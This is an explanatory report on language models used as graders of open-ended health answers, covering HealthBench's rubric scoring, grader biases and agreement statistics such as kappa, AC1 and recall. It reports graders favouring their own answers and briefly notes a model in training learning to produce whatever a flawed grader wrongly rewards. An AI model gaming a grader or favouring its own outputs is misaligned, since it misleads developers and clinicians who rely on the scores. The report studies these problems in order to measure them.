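# Language Models as Graders of Open-Ended Health Answers, and the Reliability of a Single Grader

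## Why language models are used to grade health answers

Language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, answer health questions in free text. Free text has no answer key, and clinicians do not have time to read thousands of answers, so developers and researchers often use a second language model to mark them. Many papers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. In this report, the *grader* is the model that marks, and the *answering model* is the model whose answer it marks.

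### One question, two good answers

Suppose a patient asks, "Can I drink coffee on the morning of my operation?" One model replies, "Yes, black coffee is fine until two hours before the anaesthetic, but no milk." Another replies, "You can, if you take it plain. Stop two hours ahead of the anaesthetic and leave out any dairy." Both answers are good for most healthy adults.

Comparing strings is a poor way to grade these answers. Exact match gives credit only for text identical to a stored reference, so if the first answer is the reference, the second scores zero. ROUGE, a family of measures developed for summaries, counts shared words or runs of words instead. The second answer contains 4 of the reference's 14 words. A wrong answer could read, "Yes, black coffee is fine until two hours before the anaesthetic, and so is milk." This answer is unsafe because anaesthetists treat milk as food,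 which needs a much longer gap, but it contains 12 of the 14 words and so scores well above the safe second answer on word overlap.

Newer measures such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of the words, so "dairy" can count as close to "milk". But Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, report from their earlier work that both ROUGE and BERTScore correlate poorly with human ratings of medical text.

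Multiple-choice scoring avoids the difficulty of grading open-ended answers by changing the task. An examiner can ask how long before an anaesthetic an adult must stop drinking clear fluids, offer four possible times, and check which one the model picks. A model can pick "two hours" and still fail to mention, when a patient asks about coffee, that milk is not a clear fluid. Language models first passed the US medical licensing exam in 2023, but Stanford Medicine (2025) described a pass as closer to a bare minimum. In the same article, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, said that such testing "doesn't tell us anything about what matters", meaning how a model would do in a real clinic. That slightly overstates the case, because a model that does not know the fasting rule cannot explain it. But exams did dominate the field for years. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute,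 cites a *JAMA* review which found that only 5% of evaluations used real patient data.

### Why clinicians cannot read everything

Review by clinicians remains the standard against which researchers measure other methods, but it is slow. In the study by Croxford and colleagues, physicians needed about ten minutes to score one AI-written summary of a patient's records. The best language model grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, took 22 seconds and cost about five cents. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Mayo Clinic, describes a project in which three clinicians checked 13,290 statements from hospital summaries against the patients' records. The work took 1,618 clinician hours, or about seven minutes per statement.

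Short answers take less time to grade. In another study that Genovese and colleagues describe, clinicians took about six hours to grade 94 sets of medical questions and answers, a little under four minutes each. With a grader's help, the total fell to about 35 minutes. At four minutes per answer, one clinician would need more than 300 hours to grade five models' answers to 1,000 questions. Clinicians also disagree, so a careful study needs at least two readers for each answer. Whenever a developer changes the model, its new answers have to be graded too.

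### How grading by model arose

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of language models as graders, and it concerned general chatbots. The researchers had noticed that standard tests barely distinguished a chatbot people liked from the raw model it was built on. They wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models, and had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose between pairs of answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%.

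Zheng and colleagues also named the faults that researchers have been measuring ever since:

- *Position bias* is a preference for an answer because of where it stands. They showed graders two very similar answers and then swapped the order. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%.
- *Verbosity bias* is a preference for length. They padded 23 answers by repeating each answer's list in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, GPT-4 only 9%.
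- *Self-enhancement bias* is a preference for one's own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself 25% more. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself at all. With so little data, they left the question open.
- Graders were also weak at marking mathematics. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. When the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, the failures fell to 3.

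Those graders are long out of date, but newer ones have the same faults. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that systematic biases in graders can still distort rankings of models. It also finds that length bias varies between model families (each family being one developer's line of models), so a correction tuned to one developer's grader may not work for another's. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds all three biases in graders that handle both images and text.

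The agreement figures apply less well to health answers. Zheng and colleagues asked which reply people preferred, on tasks such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii, and they acknowledge that they largely neglected safety. A graduate student's preference between two blog posts differs from a physician's judgment of whether advice about fasting is safe, so health researchers have had to check their graders again.

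### Who does what, and in which format

When a language model's health answers are graded, a second model, the grader, marks them, and clinicians supply the labels used to check the marking, called the *clinician reference*. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports a Mayo Clinic study of 1,285 exchanges between 112 surgical patients and a virtual assistant that answers questions about fasting, medicines and recovery. Two physicians independently sorted each exchange into one of four categories and settled their disagreements by discussion. The grader sorted the same exchanges and matched the physicians in 93.1% of them. The assistant and the grader both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and sharing a model in this way is common.

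The grader's task usually takes one of three formats.

A language model can score one answer at a time. Stanford CRFM's *MedHELM*, a set of medical tests for language models, has a sample prompt for rating a discharge summary from 0 to 5 on faithfulness, completeness, safety, clarity and conciseness, with a short explanation for each. This takes little computation because the grader reads each answer only once. But a single score may not show small differences between two answers, and Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores are likely to shift when the grader changes.

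The grader can instead compare two answers, such as the two about coffee, and choose the better one or call a tie. Comparison picks up finer differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 per question with five answering models to 190 with twenty. The result is also relative, so an unsafe answer can win if the other is worse.

In the third format, the grader gives yes-or-no verdicts on a list of criteria. For the coffee question, a clinician might write "says that plain coffee must stop two hours before the anaesthetic", "warns against milk" and "tells the patient to follow the hospital's own instructions if they differ". The first coffee answer meets two of these but not the third. HealthBench, OpenAI's widely used health test, uses this format. Each verdict is narrow enough for a clinician to check. However, somebody has to write the criteria, and the grader does not mark anything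 they leave out.

A grader in any of the formats may also see a reference answer, as in the mathematics trials.

### Four ways to describe a grader

*Reliability* is how closely repeated or different gradings of the same answer agree. A grader that fails the "so is milk" answer on Monday and passes it on Tuesday is unreliable.

*Validity* is how well the grading measures what it should, here clinical quality. A grader that passes the milk answer every time is perfectly reliable, but its verdict is not valid.

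*Leniency* is a tendency to give better verdicts than the clinician reference, whoever wrote the answer. A lenient grader might pass every answer that mentions the two-hour limit, even ones that clinicians would fail for leaving out milk.

*Self-preference* is a grader's tendency to score its own answers higher than their quality and its general leniency would explain. A grader shows self-preference if it takes no marks off its own answer for leaving out a warning about milk but marks down another model's answer for the same omission.

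A grader may give its own answers high marks because it favors them, because they are good, or because it gives high marks to all answers. Telling these explanations apart requires answers from several models and a reference that does not come from the grader.

Leniency is also not a fixed amount that a researcher can subtract. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a pipeline for building clinical language models, compares Google's Gemma-4-31B with GPT-4.1, the original HealthBench grader. Gemma was more lenient on criteria written for one particular conversation and stricter on the 34 general criteria that apply across many. Comparing the two graders with each other does not show which is closer to clinicians, but the difference led the developers to stop comparing their scores with published ones and to compare models only under the same grader.

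### How common the practice is

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the widest count. It is a scoping review, which maps a field without pooling study results. The reviewers searched for work from January 2023 to February 2026 and kept 134 studies. Seven were from 2024, 81 from 2025, and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

| Task | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
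| Clinical decision support, such as diagnosis and triage | 54 | 40.3% |
| Clinical language processing, mostly notes and summaries | 28 | 20.9% |
| Medical knowledge and question answering | 24 | 17.9% |
| Medical communication, mostly with patients | 22 | 16.4% |
| Other, including public health | 6 | 4.5% |

OpenAI's models served as graders in 67.2% of the studies, Google's in 26.1%, and Anthropic's in 20.1%. Many studies used models from more than one developer. The most common grader was GPT-4o, released in 2024, so much of the published evidence is about graders that developers have since replaced.

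Lingyao Li and colleagues base their comparison with experts on 13 studies that report simple agreement, 10 that report agreement corrected for chance and 13 that report correlation. Some studies may appear in more than one group, so adding these numbers does not give a reliable total of how many studies checked the grader against people.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), a smaller review, examined 49 studies. Thirteen of them (26.5%) involved no human evaluators, and the other 36 involved a median of three experts. The figure of 36 overstates how much experts checked the graders, because it includes studies in which they only looked over a sample of the grader's output afterwards, without comparing verdicts item by item.

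Tests for bias were even rarer. Chenyu Li and colleagues found none in 36 of the 49 studies. Three studies tested for position bias, two for self-preference and one for length bias. For grading, 27 studies used only OpenAI's GPT models. In 42 studies the grader marked one answer at a time, giving it a score or a label, and in the other seven it compared pairs of answers.

### Who relies on the scores

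Developers use language models to grade health answers so they can see whether a new model is better than the last. *MeditronFO* used HealthBench in this way, and OpenAI publishes HealthBench results for its own models. In three of the 49 studies in the smaller review, the grader's scores also guided the training of another model, so the new model learns to produce whatever the grader wrongly rewards.

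Benchmark builders need graders because, without them, tests could include only questions that a computer can mark by matching text. Stanford CRFM gives this reason in the MedHELM documentation, which recommends graders for tasks where exact match or ROUGE may not capture the quality of an answer.

That documentation is written for data scientists at health systems, so hospitals are at least an intended audience. It is less clear how much the scores influence purchases. In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), a STAT News article, the founder of OpenEvidence, which sells an AI tool for doctors, says he does not see benchmarks playing much of a role among doctors.

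His company still fought hard over one. In June 2026 researchers at NYU Langone Health reported that OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, did worse than general-purpose models on three sets of questions, one of them drawn from HealthBench. Palmer collected objections, including one from Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate. Bonis said that language models do the scoring in HealthBench and that "they tend to reward family resemblance".

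Bonis has a product to defend, and his objection cannot explain the whole result. The clinical tools also trailed on the one set of the three that was multiple-choice, which needs no grader. He could be right about the HealthBench questions, but the scores alone can't show whether he is. OpenEvidence separately objects that the general models may have seen the published questions in training.

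## How a grader turns an answer into a score

HealthBench, the test at issue in the OpenEvidence dispute, is a good example for tracing a grading from start to finish because other researchers have rerun it, modified it and published a grading prompt for it. OpenAI released it in May 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on the test, which covers 26 specialties and 49 languages, and that GPT-4.1 scored the answers.

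The test has 5,000 conversations, some with a single user message and others with several turns. Each ends with a user message that the answering model has to answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, count 48,562 different criteria, nearly ten per conversation. Most of them were written by physicians for a single conversation each. Writing criteria this way takes far more work than writing a few general rules, but *Health-SCORE* (2026) points out that general rubrics often miss errors that depend on the context.

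Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with positive points for something a good answer should contain and negative points for something it should not. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a freely available version of the test, classifies 39% of the criteria as measuring completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions. A smaller set, HealthBench Hard, has 1,000 conversations that models handle badly. Another, HealthBench Consensus, has 3,671 conversations and uses only the 34 general criteria on which physicians strongly agreed.

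### One grading, step by step

The answering model first replies to the last message in the conversation. A program then builds a prompt for the grader from instructions, a single criterion, and the whole conversation including the reply. The grader returns a short explanation and a field named "criteria_met", which is either true or false. The program makes a separate call for each criterion, so one conversation can take 10 to 20 calls, and one run of the full test takes more than 48,000.

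The program, not the grader, looks up the points for each criterion and adds them. Pombal and colleagues state that the grader has no access to the points, and Inspect Evals does not list them among the grader's inputs. Hiding the points prevents the size of a reward or penalty from influencing the verdict. It also means the grader must infer from the wording alone whether a criterion describes something good or bad.

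Grading one criterion per call keeps each task narrow, but the grader has to reread the conversation every time. A developer can save computation by putting all the criteria into one prompt. It is not obvious which approach is better. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* compares five ways of scoring a single answer, from one overall rubric to criterion-by-criterion grading, and favours simpler methods, as its title indicates, although its tasks were not specific to health.

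### From verdicts to a score

The formula for one answer is:

score = points of all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points

Negative points can lower the numerator but are not counted in the denominator, so the highest possible score is 1 and there is no fixed lower limit.

The first coffee answer in the previous section was "Yes, black coffee is fine until two hours before the anaesthetic, but no milk." A grader might score it against four positive criteria and one negative one, all written by a physician.

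| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that plain coffee must stop two hours before the anaesthetic | +7 | Met | 7 |
| Warns against milk | +6 | Met | 6 |
| Tells the patient to follow the hospital's own instructions if they differ | +4 | Not met | 0 |
| Says that some conditions, such as diabetes, can change the limit | +3 | Not met | 0 |
| Presents the two-hour limit as safe for everyone | −5 | Not met | 0 |

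The answer earns 13 of 20 points, a score of 0.65. The last verdict is debatable, though. The answer never says "everyone", but it gives the limit without any exception, so another grader might reasonably decide that the criterion is met, which would lower the total to 8 and the score to 0.40. If the grader instead overlooks the words "but no milk", the total is 7 and the score is 0.35.

A single error of 0.25 barely changes an average over 5,000 conversations, and errors in opposite directions largely cancel out, but errors in the same direction add up. A grader that wrongly takes off 0.25 in one conversation out of five lowers the average by 0.05, nearly the whole gap between OpenAI's o3 (0.60) and xAI's Grok 3 (0.54) in the original results.

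The points themselves have drawn criticism. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark, objects that people wrote and weighted the criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one above another. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, could not find guidance on the point system in OpenAI's paper, so they gave every criterion the same weight. The resulting scores correlated at 0.993 with scores based on the physicians' points, which suggests that the exact weights may matter very little for ordering answers. But they left out the negative criteria, where a large penalty can outweigh everything else.

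In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested DR. INFO, a clinical assistant made by their own company, Synduct. In one conversation, a clinician describes a haemophilia patient with a joint bleed whose blood pressure keeps dropping even after treatment with clotting factor. The criteria they show are +10 for telling the user to call for help within the first sentence or two, −10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help, +7 for mentioning fluids, and +8 for recommending clotting factor with a specific dose. DR. INFO mentioned fluids and clotting factor, but gave no dose and did not tell the clinician to call for help. It therefore received 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12.

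Implementations handle the −0.12 differently. Ravichandran and colleagues' pseudocode immediately raises any negative score to zero. Inspect Evals keeps the negative score and limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares models on five health benchmarks, also keeps negative scores and limits only the final average for HealthBench Professional, a later version aimed at clinicians' tasks.

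Suppose one answer scores 1.0 and another −0.6. Their average is 0.2, but it becomes 0.5 if the program first raises the −0.6 to zero. Raising negative scores to zero before averaging can never lower the average, and the increase is largest on HealthBench Hard, where bad answers are common. Ravichandran and colleagues report 0.68 for DR. INFO on that set and 0.46 for GPT-5, but they took the general-purpose models' scores from published results. If those results were averaged with negative scores left in, part of DR. INFO's lead may come from the difference in averaging.

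A HealthBench score is also not the percentage of answers that are correct. Physicians working without AI scored 0.13, but OpenAI notes that doctors don't usually write chat-style replies. Because 39% of the criteria assess completeness, a short reply earns few points even when all of it is right. A reply can also earn a moderate score despite missing something important. In another of Synduct's examples, a clinician writes that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is "going downhill fast" and losing oxygen. DR. INFO's reply scored 0.5 because it earned full points for relevance but none for emergency referral.

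### Where a yes-or-no verdict breaks down

Many criteria have more than one requirement. The haemophilia criterion about clotting factor requires both a recommendation and a specific dose. The grading prompt that Pombal and colleagues reproduce counts a criterion as met only if the answer meets every part of it. DR. INFO recommended clotting factor without giving a dose and got 0 of the 8 points, the same score as an answer that never mentioned clotting factor.

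The prompt makes an exception for lists that begin with "such as", "for example" or "including", which it treats as illustrations. Its example is a criterion about the side effects of iron tablets, "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". An answer that mentions only cramps still passes. This exception is sensible, but it means that a phrase like "such as" can change the verdict. The coffee answer, which says only "no milk", would fail "warns against milk, cream and yoghurt" but pass "warns against dairy products such as milk, cream and yoghurt".

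The exception is riskier when applied to the word "including", because a physician who writes "lists warning signs, including chest pain" very likely wants chest pain in the answer. Under the exception, an answer that lists other warning signs but omits chest pain can still earn the points.

Negative criteria cause a different kind of mistake, because "met" means the answer has the fault described. The prompt uses two examples to address this. In one, a user asks whether smoking is good for you and the model correctly says no. The criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information", so the right verdict is "not met". A grader that judges whether the answer is good, instead of whether the description fits, will get these verdicts backwards. In the haemophilia case, it would return "not met" for the missing call for help because the answer did badly. This would remove the 10-point penalty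 and raise the score from −0.12 to 0.28. Pombal and colleagues also find that negative criteria make graders more prone to favour their own answers.

The haemophilia rubric also covers the call for help twice, once as a reward and once as a penalty. An opening sentence telling the clinician to call the rapid response team would have earned the +10 and avoided the −10, raising the score from −0.12 to 0.68. Because the grader judges the two criteria in separate calls, its verdicts can contradict each other. It could find that the answer opens with a call for help and also that the answer never directs the user to seek help.

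Vague wording is harder to repair with instructions. One criterion in the Inspect Evals documentation takes off two points if an answer "gives overly complex technical explanation". Ravichandran and colleagues show another that gives five points for a "factually correct and safe, complete response", which combines three requirements without defining any of them. Google Research developed detailed yes-or-no rubrics for health answers because they leave less room for subjective interpretation than rating scales, though graders have many more items to check. These rubrics only work if the items are specific, because a grader applying a yes-or-no criterion with the word "overly" in it still has to judge a matter of degree and choose its own cut-off.

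### The same answer under other methods

Other methods would give the coffee answer quite different results. The results below are invented, but plausible for a careful grader.

| Method | Possible result | What the result does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no criteria | 0.65 | Anything that no criterion mentions |
| 0 to 5 on several qualities | Accuracy 5, completeness 3, safety 4, clarity 5 | Which warnings are missing |
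| Comparison with a reference answer | Partial match, hospital's instructions missing | Whether the reference is itself complete |
| Checking claim by claim against a record | 3 of 3 claims supported | Anything the answer leaves out |
| Ranking against the other two coffee answers | Tied for first of three | Whether the best answer is good enough |

*Scores on a scale* take the least work to set up, because nobody has to write criteria for each question, but it is hard to decide what each number means. DeLucia and colleagues tried two scales for completeness. On the three-point scale, 1 means an omission of great clinical significance, 2 means one of little significance and 3 means no omission. The five-point scale runs from a critical omission with high potential for harm to an answer that anticipates what the patient will need. They also used a checklist, scored as the fraction of criteria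 met. They set the minimum score for a "complete" answer at 2 on the three-point scale, 4 on the five-point scale and 0.75 on the checklist.

The coffee answer could pass or fail depending on which scoring method a researcher picked. If the grader rates the missing hospital instructions as a minor omission, the answer gets 2 out of 3, which counts as complete. On the checklist, it meets two of the four positive criteria and scores 0.5, which counts as incomplete.

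A scale can also measure a single property, such as harm, that an average might hide. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) use HealthBench to measure medical ability and a separate test in which a grader rates the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. They count ratings of 1 and 2 as safe and report the share of safe answers. An answer with one dangerous sentence among many good ones may score well on HealthBench but should fail the harm test.

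*Comparison with a reference answer* gives the grader a fixed standard and works well when a question has one right answer, but health questions often have several. If the reference for the coffee question left out diabetes, a grader might give an answer no credit for mentioning it, or even mark it as an error. DeLucia and colleagues add that reference answers rarely exist for the questions people ask in real use.

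*Checking claim by claim* splits the answer into separate statements: black coffee is allowed, the limit is two hours before the anaesthetic, and milk is not allowed. The grader then looks for support for each statement, for example in the hospital's fasting leaflet. The clinicians in the Mayo Clinic project on hospital summaries did the same by hand. Of the methods, this one is best at catching invented facts. If the record shows that the surgeon told this patient to take nothing after midnight, the first two claims fail, even if they match the general guidance. But the method doesn't penalise omissions, so an answer consisting only of "no milk" would get full marks.

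In *ranking*, the grader puts several answers in order or, in the simplest case, chooses between two. Pombal and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and recorded a tie if the grader picked different winners. Ranking a longer list takes fewer calls than comparing every pair, but all the answers have to fit into one prompt.

Some rubrics allow more than yes or no. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), most criteria have four possible outcomes: 1 for met, 0.5 for partly met, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. In one example, the grader marked one criterion as met, three as partly met and three as omitted, for a score of 35.71 out of 100. With only yes or no, the same answer would have scored 14.29 if "partly met" counted as no and 57.14 if it counted as yes. The scheme also penalizes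 errors more than omissions, whereas in HealthBench both get zero on a positive criterion, and an error loses points only if a physician has written a negative criterion for it.

Under the strictest scoring rule, an answer fails unless it passes every check. *InclusionMed* uses the same 0-to-100 scale to report results on two benchmarks with this rule, PhysicianBench and CHI-Bench, and on HealthBench Professional, which gives partial credit. The coffee answer would get 65 with partial credit and 0 without it. Two models' scores on the same benchmark may be comparable, but a 50 on PhysicianBench represents very different performance from a 50 on HealthBench Professional.

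### The grader is a setting

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute for people who build tests with its software, describes a grader model as "part of the measurement instrument". Researchers change that instrument often. Inspect Evals uses GPT-4o mini by default, a smaller and older model than GPT-4.1, and a user can replace it with one option on the command line. Its maintainers have published their results next to OpenAI's:

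| Answering model | Conversations in the rerun | GPT-4o mini as grader | OpenAI's published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | All 5,000 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | All 5,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 250 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| o1 | 250 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 250 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| o3 | 250 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

In the rerun, the weakest models score higher and the strongest score lower than in OpenAI's results, so the scores are closer together. The changes are larger on HealthBench Hard, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 0.02 to 0.21 and o1 rose from 0.08 to 0.18, which moved Claude from behind o1 to slightly ahead.

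The grader may not be responsible for all of this. Most of the reruns used only 250 conversations, and the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that OpenAI tested was no longer available. Still, the standard error for Claude on the Hard set was 0.017, so the jump is much too large to be due to chance unless those 250 conversations were unusually easy. The standard error can't reveal a grader problem, because Inspect Evals calculates it by repeatedly resampling the existing scores, so it reflects the choice of conversations but not the choice of grader.

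The maintainers tested three newer graders against a set of physicians' verdicts, found no statistically significant difference, and kept GPT-4o mini even though they call it outdated. But similar agreement with physicians does not guarantee similar scores. Suppose two graders judge the same 100 positive criteria, and one wrongly passes 10 while the other wrongly fails 10. They are equally accurate, but the first gives 20 more passes than the second.

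Work from 2026 has no standard grader. Shi and colleagues name GPT-4 as their HealthBench grader. DeLucia and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to produce reference scores, then tested Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini against them. Pombal and colleagues ran 12 graders, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, and used the majority vote of five large models as their reference. *MeditronFO* used Gemma-4-31B.

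This makes small differences between published scores hard to interpret. On HealthBench Professional, The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores of 48.1 for GPT-5.4, 47.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.7 for doctors. The 1.1-point gap between the models may be meaningful if the same grader marked all the answers with the same settings, but it shows almost nothing if the scores come from separate runs with different graders. In the Inspect Evals rerun of the original test, o3's score fell by more than nine points.

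HealthBench Professional also adjusts the score for the length of each answer. LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark results, treats the length-adjusted score as the one to compare.

Graders also sometimes fail to return a usable verdict, and evaluations handle this differently. *InclusionMed* counts runs that are still invalid after several attempts as failures of the answering model. Under UK AISI's policy, a scoring failure is an error, not a verdict on the model. In HealthBench, treating a missing verdict as "not met" can hurt or help the model, which gets no points on a positive criterion but also no penalty on a negative one.

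OpenAI, which created HealthBench, published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026, and revised the model's HealthBench results on September 22 because of a misconfiguration in the original runs. In its section on safety tests, the card also warns that graders, policies and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in older system cards.

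## How agreement between graders and clinicians is measured

Several statistics measure how closely a grader's verdicts match the clinician reference. On the same data, one statistic can be 0.36 and another 0.90.

### One table, four figures

Suppose a clinician and a grader each sort 100 answers about fasting before surgery into acceptable and unacceptable.

| | Grader: acceptable | Grader: unacceptable | Total |
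|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician: acceptable | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Clinician: unacceptable | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of answers that get the same verdict from both:

agreement = (88 + 3) ÷ 100 = 0.91

Percent agreement is the natural figure to report first, but it can be high even when the grader can't tell good answers from bad ones. If a clinician passes 90% of answers, a grader that passes every answer without reading any will agree with the clinician 90% of the time.

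*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by taking out the agreement that two raters would reach if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other:

kappa = (agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa measures how much two raters who sort things into categories agree beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The clinician passes 90% of the answers, the grader passes 95%, and they agree on 91%. By chance alone, both would pass 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 of the answers and both would fail 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the expected agreement is 0.86. Kappa is then (0.91 − 0.86) ÷ (1 − 0.86), or about 0.36. A version called Fleiss' kappa covers more than two raters.

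*PABAK*, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, sets the expected agreement at one half, however common each verdict is. With two categories the formula becomes:

PABAK = 2 × agreement − 1 = 0.82

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) reports it beside kappa because it is less affected when most verdicts fall in one category. But it is percent agreement on a different scale, so it always ranks graders in the same order as percent agreement.

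*Gwet's AC1* has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. If p is the average share of answers that the two raters pass, here 0.925, then:

AC1 = (agreement − 2p(1 − p)) ÷ (1 − 2p(1 − p))

The chance term is 0.139 and AC1 is about 0.90. Researchers use AC1, like PABAK, when one verdict is much more common than the other.

### Why kappa and AC1 differ

Kappa drops when nearly all the cases fall into one category. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a textbook extract, works through a table of 94 cases in which the raters disagree on 8, almost the same rate as in the fasting example. But only about 70% of those cases fall into the larger category, so expected agreement is 0.57 instead of 0.86, and kappa is 0.80 instead of 0.36.

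Statisticians disagree about whether it is a flaw that kappa can be low when raters agree on most cases. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, treats it as a paradox. In one example, two raters agree on 118 of 125 people, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is slightly below zero. Gwet argues that raters guess only when they are unsure, so only some of their verdicts can match by luck. Gwet's alternative statistic, AC1, estimates a lot of guessing when the verdicts are evenly split between categories and very little when most fall into one. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, found that the paradox starts to appear once one category holds more than about 60% of cases, and they suggest that AC1 might always be the better choice.

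Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2p(1 − p), which AC1 uses as the probability of chance agreement, is the probability that two unrelated raters disagree. As a result, AC1 rises as one verdict becomes more common, even if the rate of agreement stays the same. In their example, two raters each say yes to 90% of cases but never say no to the same case, so they disagree on 20% of cases, the most those rates allow. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

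For health answers, this objection is the stronger one, because the rare verdict is usually the important one. Gwet's two raters never agreed on a negative case. If the negatives were dangerous answers, a figure near zero would fairly describe the raters' agreement.

The choice also affects the words researchers use to describe agreement. Many use a scale by Landis and Koch, which calls 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". On that scale, the fasting grader is fair by kappa and almost perfect by AC1. Landis and Koch designed the scale for kappa and, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out, acknowledged that its cut-offs were arbitrary. Researchers who test graders still use it for AC1, although Vach and Gerke advise against doing so, as does a guide for radiologists, *Some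 common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

### Which figure matters for safety

*Recall*, the share of unacceptable answers that the grader catches, is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30 here. It shows that the grader passed the other seven unacceptable answers, which none of the four figures shows.

Two more invented graders, marking the same 100 answers, show how far recall and the agreement statistics can diverge. The first passes every answer, while the second catches nine of the ten unacceptable answers but also fails 20 good ones.

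| | First grader | Passes everything | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0 | 0.37 |
| PABAK | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Unacceptable answers caught | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Good answers wrongly failed | 2 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 20 of 90 |

The grader that passes everything scores almost as high on AC1 as the first grader, and the strict grader scores much lower. Kappa is clearly lower for the grader that passes everything but nearly the same for the other two. The strict grader is clearly the best at stopping unsafe answers from reaching patients, though somebody has to reread the 20 good answers it fails. It would be a poor choice for estimating how often a model answers well, because it fails 29 answers and the clinician fails only 10.

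In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off at University Hospital Essen. Their graders looked for errors in German letters that explain treatment recommendations to cancer patients. The setup with the highest recall (0.90) had the lowest AC1 (0.517) because it raised so many false alarms. The researchers prioritized recall, reasoning that a missed error can do more damage than an unnecessary flag.

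Recall is calculated only from the unacceptable answers, so the estimate is imprecise when there are few of them. If a grader catches three out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.60. A sample of 100 answers may be enough to estimate percent agreement but still provide very little information about safety, so a study meant to measure recall has to deliberately include many unacceptable answers.

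### Scores, F1 and AUC

Three other statistics appear often in studies of graders.

The *intraclass correlation* is used for numerical scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5. It measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between answers rather than from the raters. It has several versions, and some can hide a grader's leniency. Suppose a clinician scores three answers 2, 3 and 4, and a grader scores them 3, 4 and 5. The consistency version and an ordinary correlation are both 1, because the order and the gaps are the same. The absolute agreement version is 0.67, because the grader scores every answer one point higher than the clinician does.

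Researchers use *macro F1* when the grades are categories and they treat the clinicians' labels as the truth. F1 combines recall and precision (the share of flagged answers that deserved the flag) into one number that is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The first fasting grader has an F1 of 0.95 for acceptable answers and 0.40 for unacceptable ones, so its macro F1 is 0.68.

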